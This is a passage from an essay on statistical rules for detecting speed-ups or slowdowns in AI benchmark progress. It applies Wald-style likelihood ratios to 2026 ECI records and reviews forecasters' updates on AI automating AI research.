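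Wald's boundaries are set from error rates, but the probability that a change is real also depends on its prior probability. A cumulative likelihood ratio of 16 raises a 10% probability to 64% but a 2% probability only to 25%. The evidence can therefore cross the upper boundary while a forecaster still thinks the change is probably not real. For this reason, high-stakes decisions should be based directly on the probability and the consequences of each possible error.

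### A proposed rule

The rule below is a new proposal that combines these results. Nobody has tested it on other periods, and a forecaster could reasonably choose different numbers before starting.

1. **Fix the comparison in advance.** Choose the metric, the version of its scores, the old trend line and the date from which to look for a change. Compare four possibilities: the slope stays the same, doubles, halves or falls to zero. Give each a starting probability.
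2. **Update every month.** Score each new record by its distance from the four lines. If there is no record, use the chance of such a long gap at each pace. When a record arrives, its score replaces the evidence from the gap before it, so that one delay doesn't count twice. If two records arrive within two weeks, use only the higher one.
3. **Flag a jump at once.** Do this when a record reaches the upper edge of the 90% band for the next record. The flag means only that one release is unusually good, and should trigger only cheap checks.
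4. **Confirm a speed-up with later models.** Declare one when the likelihood ratio against the old slope reaches 16 and at least two records after the flag fit a steeper slope better than a single jump.
5. **Wait before declaring a slowdown.** Require a likelihood ratio of 16, at least six months since the suspected break, and a second metric that also shows a slowdown and isn't saturated.
6. **Budget the false alarms.** Decide in advance how many flags and declarations are acceptable in a year of normal progress.

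Declaring a slowdown requires the same likelihood ratio as declaring a speed-up. It also has extra conditions because gaps between records can have other causes that the ratio may leave out, such as release schedules and withheld models. The six-month wait before declaring a slowdown is longer than any gap in the reasoning trend so far, and slightly longer than the ideal delay of 5.6 months for detecting a halving on the ECI. Forecasters should still update their probabilities during the wait.

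The second metric needs room for scores to rise and a fixed test set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Neither score leaves later models much room to improve. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports only 62.7% for the same model with its standard software, which lets the model keep notes as it works. So whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on who runs it and how. A forecaster who switched between these set-ups could record a jump or a collapse even though the model hadn't changed.

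The band for step 3 should contain nine records in ten, with about one in twenty falling above it. At seven records a year, the chance of at least one false flag above the band in a normal year is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. That is tolerable if a flag leads only to a few extra checks. The chance that a likelihood ratio reaches 16 by luck is at most 1 in 16, however long the test runs. If a forecaster restarts the speed-up and slowdown tests every year, the chance that either leads to a false declaration is at most about 12% a year. Limiting that combined chance to 5% would require a threshold of 40 for each ratio. A forecaster who prefers reviews on planned dates could use error spending instead.

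### The summer of 2026 under the rule

The ECI data from June to November 2026 are a useful trial of the rule because they include a long gap followed by a surprisingly high score. They aren't an independent test, since they were known before the rule existed.

The baseline is Epoch AI's September line, which stands at 161.95 on 9 June and rises by 14.2 points a year. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.48 that day. The starting probabilities are 85% for the old slope and 5% for each of the three changes.

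The calculation takes the gaps between records from the earlier example of monthly contenders. On average, a record comes every 53 days at the old pace, about every 37 days if the slope doubles and about every 85 days if it halves. If progress stalls, lucky scores still produce a record about every 180 days. The gaps vary as much as those in the ECI's history, with a standard deviation of half the mean.

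| Date | Days without a record | Old slope | Doubled | Halved | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 0 | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 9 July | 30 | 84% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| 9 August | 61 | 76% | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| 31 August | 83 | 62% | 1% | 13% | 25% |
| 17 September, if no record had come | 100 | 46% | 0% | 15% | 39% |

The first month hardly matters because 30-day gaps are normal. By the end of August, the probability of some kind of slowdown had risen from 10% to 38%. Companies were still trying to beat the record. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July, fell about a point short.

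A forecaster following the rule still wouldn't have declared a slowdown. The likelihood ratio, averaged over a halving and a stall, was about 5 and wouldn't have reached 16 until around 29 September. Less than three months had passed. The record had also risen in July on a second metric, the Artificial Analysis index, which scored Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62.

Someone with a lower threshold, who planned to review their spending once the probability of a slowdown reached 30%, would have done so in late August. The formula would support that threshold if a false alarm did less than half as much harm as a miss.

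#### What the lower edge of the band means

The lower edge of Epoch AI's band reached Fable 5's score on about 17 September. The band predicts the score of the next record, not how long the current one should last, so that date doesn't mark when a slowdown became statistically significant. The lower edge keeps rising, so it eventually reaches any record that stays unbeaten.

The edge of the band becomes informative when a company releases a model meant to set a record. If a flagship model had come out after 17 September and failed to beat 162.48, its score would have been below the band, which should happen only about once in twenty releases at the old pace. That rate applies only to models good enough to belong on the frontier trend, so an ordinary release that falls short is much weaker evidence of a slowdown. If no company had released anything, the only evidence would have been the gap.

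The crossing date also depends on the version of the index. Fable 5's first published score, reported by ProPakistani in June, was 161, and the lower edge of the September band reached that level around 6 August. The revision of the score to 162.48 moved the crossing by six weeks.

#### September

New records ended the gap before the lower edge reached Fable 5's score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which Lee put at 164, around 1 September. GPT-6 Astra, which Lee put at 166, followed on 3 September, two weeks before the crossing.

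Step 2 counts only the higher of the two. The old line was at 165.3 on 3 September, while a doubled slope would have reached 168.6, a halved slope 163.6 and a stall 162.0. Half the width of Epoch AI's band on that date is 4.4 points, or a standard deviation of 2.7 on a bell curve. With that spread, a score of 166 is 0.64 times as likely under a doubling as under the old slope, 0.70 times as likely under a halving and 0.34 times as likely under a stall.

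When these ratios replace the evidence from the gap, the probability of the old slope rises to 91%, and the combined probability of a halving or stall falls from 38% to about 6%. The forecaster was right to worry more during the summer and less in September, but neither change requires an announcement.

#### November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its ECI score of 174 was 6 points above the old line, almost exactly at the band's upper edge of about 173.9. Epoch AI gave the score as a whole number, so the exact value could be between 173.5 and 174.5, above or below the edge. A forecaster who applied step 3 to the published number would have flagged a jump.

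With the same spread of 2.7 points, a score of 174 is 12.8 times as likely if the slope doubled in June as if it stayed the same. Multiplying this by Astra's 0.64 gives a likelihood ratio of about 8 for a doubling. This is halfway to Wald's upper boundary and raises the probability of a doubling from 5% to 33%. The ratio for a slowdown falls to about 0.02, far below the lower boundary of 0.21, so the forecaster can stop suspecting a slowdown.

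The ratio depends heavily on the spread. If the spread included only the 1.16-point scatter of records around the line, Fable 5.2's score alone would be about a million times as likely with a doubling as without one. No single benchmark score can be such strong evidence, because errors in the trend line and the index are much more likely than one in a million. Even a ratio of 8 is somewhat too high, because the calculation treats the two scores as independent when they share some of their error. Counting Fable 5.1 as well would cut the ratio to about 2.

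The rule also requires two later records to separate a speed-up from a jump. Suppose the next good release comes on 9 February 2027. If Fable 5.2 was mostly a lucky result, the old trend predicts a score of about 171.5, which wouldn't be a record. A lasting 6-point jump would give about 177.5, and a slope that doubled in June would give 181. One score would help distinguish these cases, but with an error of nearly 3 points it can't reliably separate the last two.

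Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI later in November. Because a second company reached that level, an error in one model's score is less likely to explain the jump. The two releases were too close together to help much in estimating the slope.

The second index doesn't show a jump. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model in first place with 65 points, one fewer than Fable 5.1 had in September. The apparent decline probably comes from a revision, because Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 57 instead of its original 61. If the revision took the same 4 points off Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 gained about 3 points in ten weeks. Fable 5.1 had gained 4 points over Fable 5 in twelve weeks, so the pace was about the same.

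### How much the result depends on the starting point

The November result depends on both the starting probabilities and the version of the index. Bogaart and colleagues' November newsletter gives Astra 169 points instead of 166. Epoch AI had switched to its Bayesian method by then, and it may also have had more results for the model. The table compares three treatments of the scores:

- **As first published** uses 166 for Astra and 174 for Fable 5.2, from different versions of the index.
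- **November scores** uses 169 and 174, but still compares them with the September trend line.
- **Shifted scores** assumes that the November scale reads 3 points too high for the best models and uses 166 and 171.

| Starting probabilities | Slowdown, 31 August | Doubling, as first published | Doubling, November scores | Doubling, shifted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old slope 97%, each change 1% | 10% | 8% | 25% | 1% |
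| Old slope 85%, each change 5% | 38% | 33% | 66% | 4% |
| Old slope 55%, each change 15% | 73% | 69% | 90% | 16% |

The likelihood ratio for a doubling is 8 with the first treatment, which is half of Wald's upper boundary of 16. It is 33 with the second, which is past the boundary, and 0.7 with the third, which is slight evidence against a doubling. The 3-point shift is probably too large, because the new method changed scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. But the choice of version clearly matters as much as whether the forecaster is sceptical or open-minded.

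A forecaster could solve most of this problem by refitting the old trend line with the November version of every score. Until then, it is reasonable to flag a jump but not to declare a speed-up. The conclusion about the slowdown is much more robust. The likelihood ratio for a slowdown ends below 0.06 in all three treatments, so even the forecaster who was 73% sure of one at the end of August should have abandoned the idea by mid-November.

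The starting probabilities need justification because they produce the wide range in the table. The slope of the ECI has had one clear change since 2023. One change in about three and a half years suggests a roughly 13% chance of a change in any six months, close to the 15% total in the middle row. A single past change is very little evidence, so a forecaster should publish the likelihood ratio along with the final probability, so that readers can apply the ratio to their own starting probabilities.

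### Two real updates

The absence of a jump can be evidence too, as in Greenblatt's August 2025 update. Very fast progress had seemed plausible for that year but hadn't happened. Greenblatt wrote that there had been no very large jumps despite large increases in reinforcement learning and several very large training runs. Greenblatt lowered the probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

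The first change implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, and the second about 0.8. These are moderate updates, as they should be when the evidence is that something unusual didn't happen. They also imply that a jump would have had a much larger effect. For example, if Greenblatt had given very fast progress a 20% chance at the start of the year, seeing it should have raised the 2029 forecast from 25% to 65%.

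Greenblatt also noted evidence in the other direction from the same months. Horizons had grown at or above the usual pace, which made a plateau soon after GPT-4 less likely and could have justified raising the 2033 forecast. Greenblatt judged that the absence of a jump mattered more, but mainly for the earlier date. A forecaster who kept only one number for "fast progress" would have missed this distinction.

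A commenter asked whether this was too large an update from one model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. This is the effort problem again, because a modest release is weak evidence about what a company could do. But Greenblatt's forecast covered most of a year and several companies.

Progress was then faster than Greenblatt expected. In the post, Greenblatt predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years, but by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months. This doesn't show that the update was a mistake when Greenblatt made it, because a forecaster who correctly lowers a probability in quiet periods will sometimes have to raise it again.

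Lifland and colleagues made a much larger update in the other direction in November 2026. METR had estimated that overall progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had published forecasts from its model, and even the most aggressive version, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a less than 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November.

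In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. After METR's report, all the forecasters expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They said the report was the biggest of many factors that had influenced them.

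Raising a 4% chance to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24. METR's estimate might be strong enough if its only errors were statistical. But other reasonable analyses of the same data gave an overall pace as low as 1.1 times the old one, and the 80% share for AI was a guess based partly on evidence that outsiders can't see.

Another reason for a large update is that a very surprising result casts doubt on the model that made it surprising. Suppose a forecaster has 90% confidence in a model that gives an outcome a 4% chance, and 10% confidence in a rival model that gives it a 40% chance. If the outcome occurs, the rival becomes slightly more likely than the original, at 53% to 47%. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong, but their analysis was preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

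The main calculation kept the old model and selected the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November. In half of those, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. Requiring the futures to also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May made the forecast later, because the typical future that reached 1.7 had risen faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. A single recent estimate therefore changed the forecast a great deal, and adding an earlier one partly reversed the change.

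Conservation of expected evidence allows the two updates to differ in size. Suppose a forecaster in August 2026 gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, and would have raised it to 60% on learning of a 1.7-fold acceleration. If the forecaster gave that news a 4% chance, its absence should have lowered the forecast only from 20% to 18.3%. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest 5% would not record that change.
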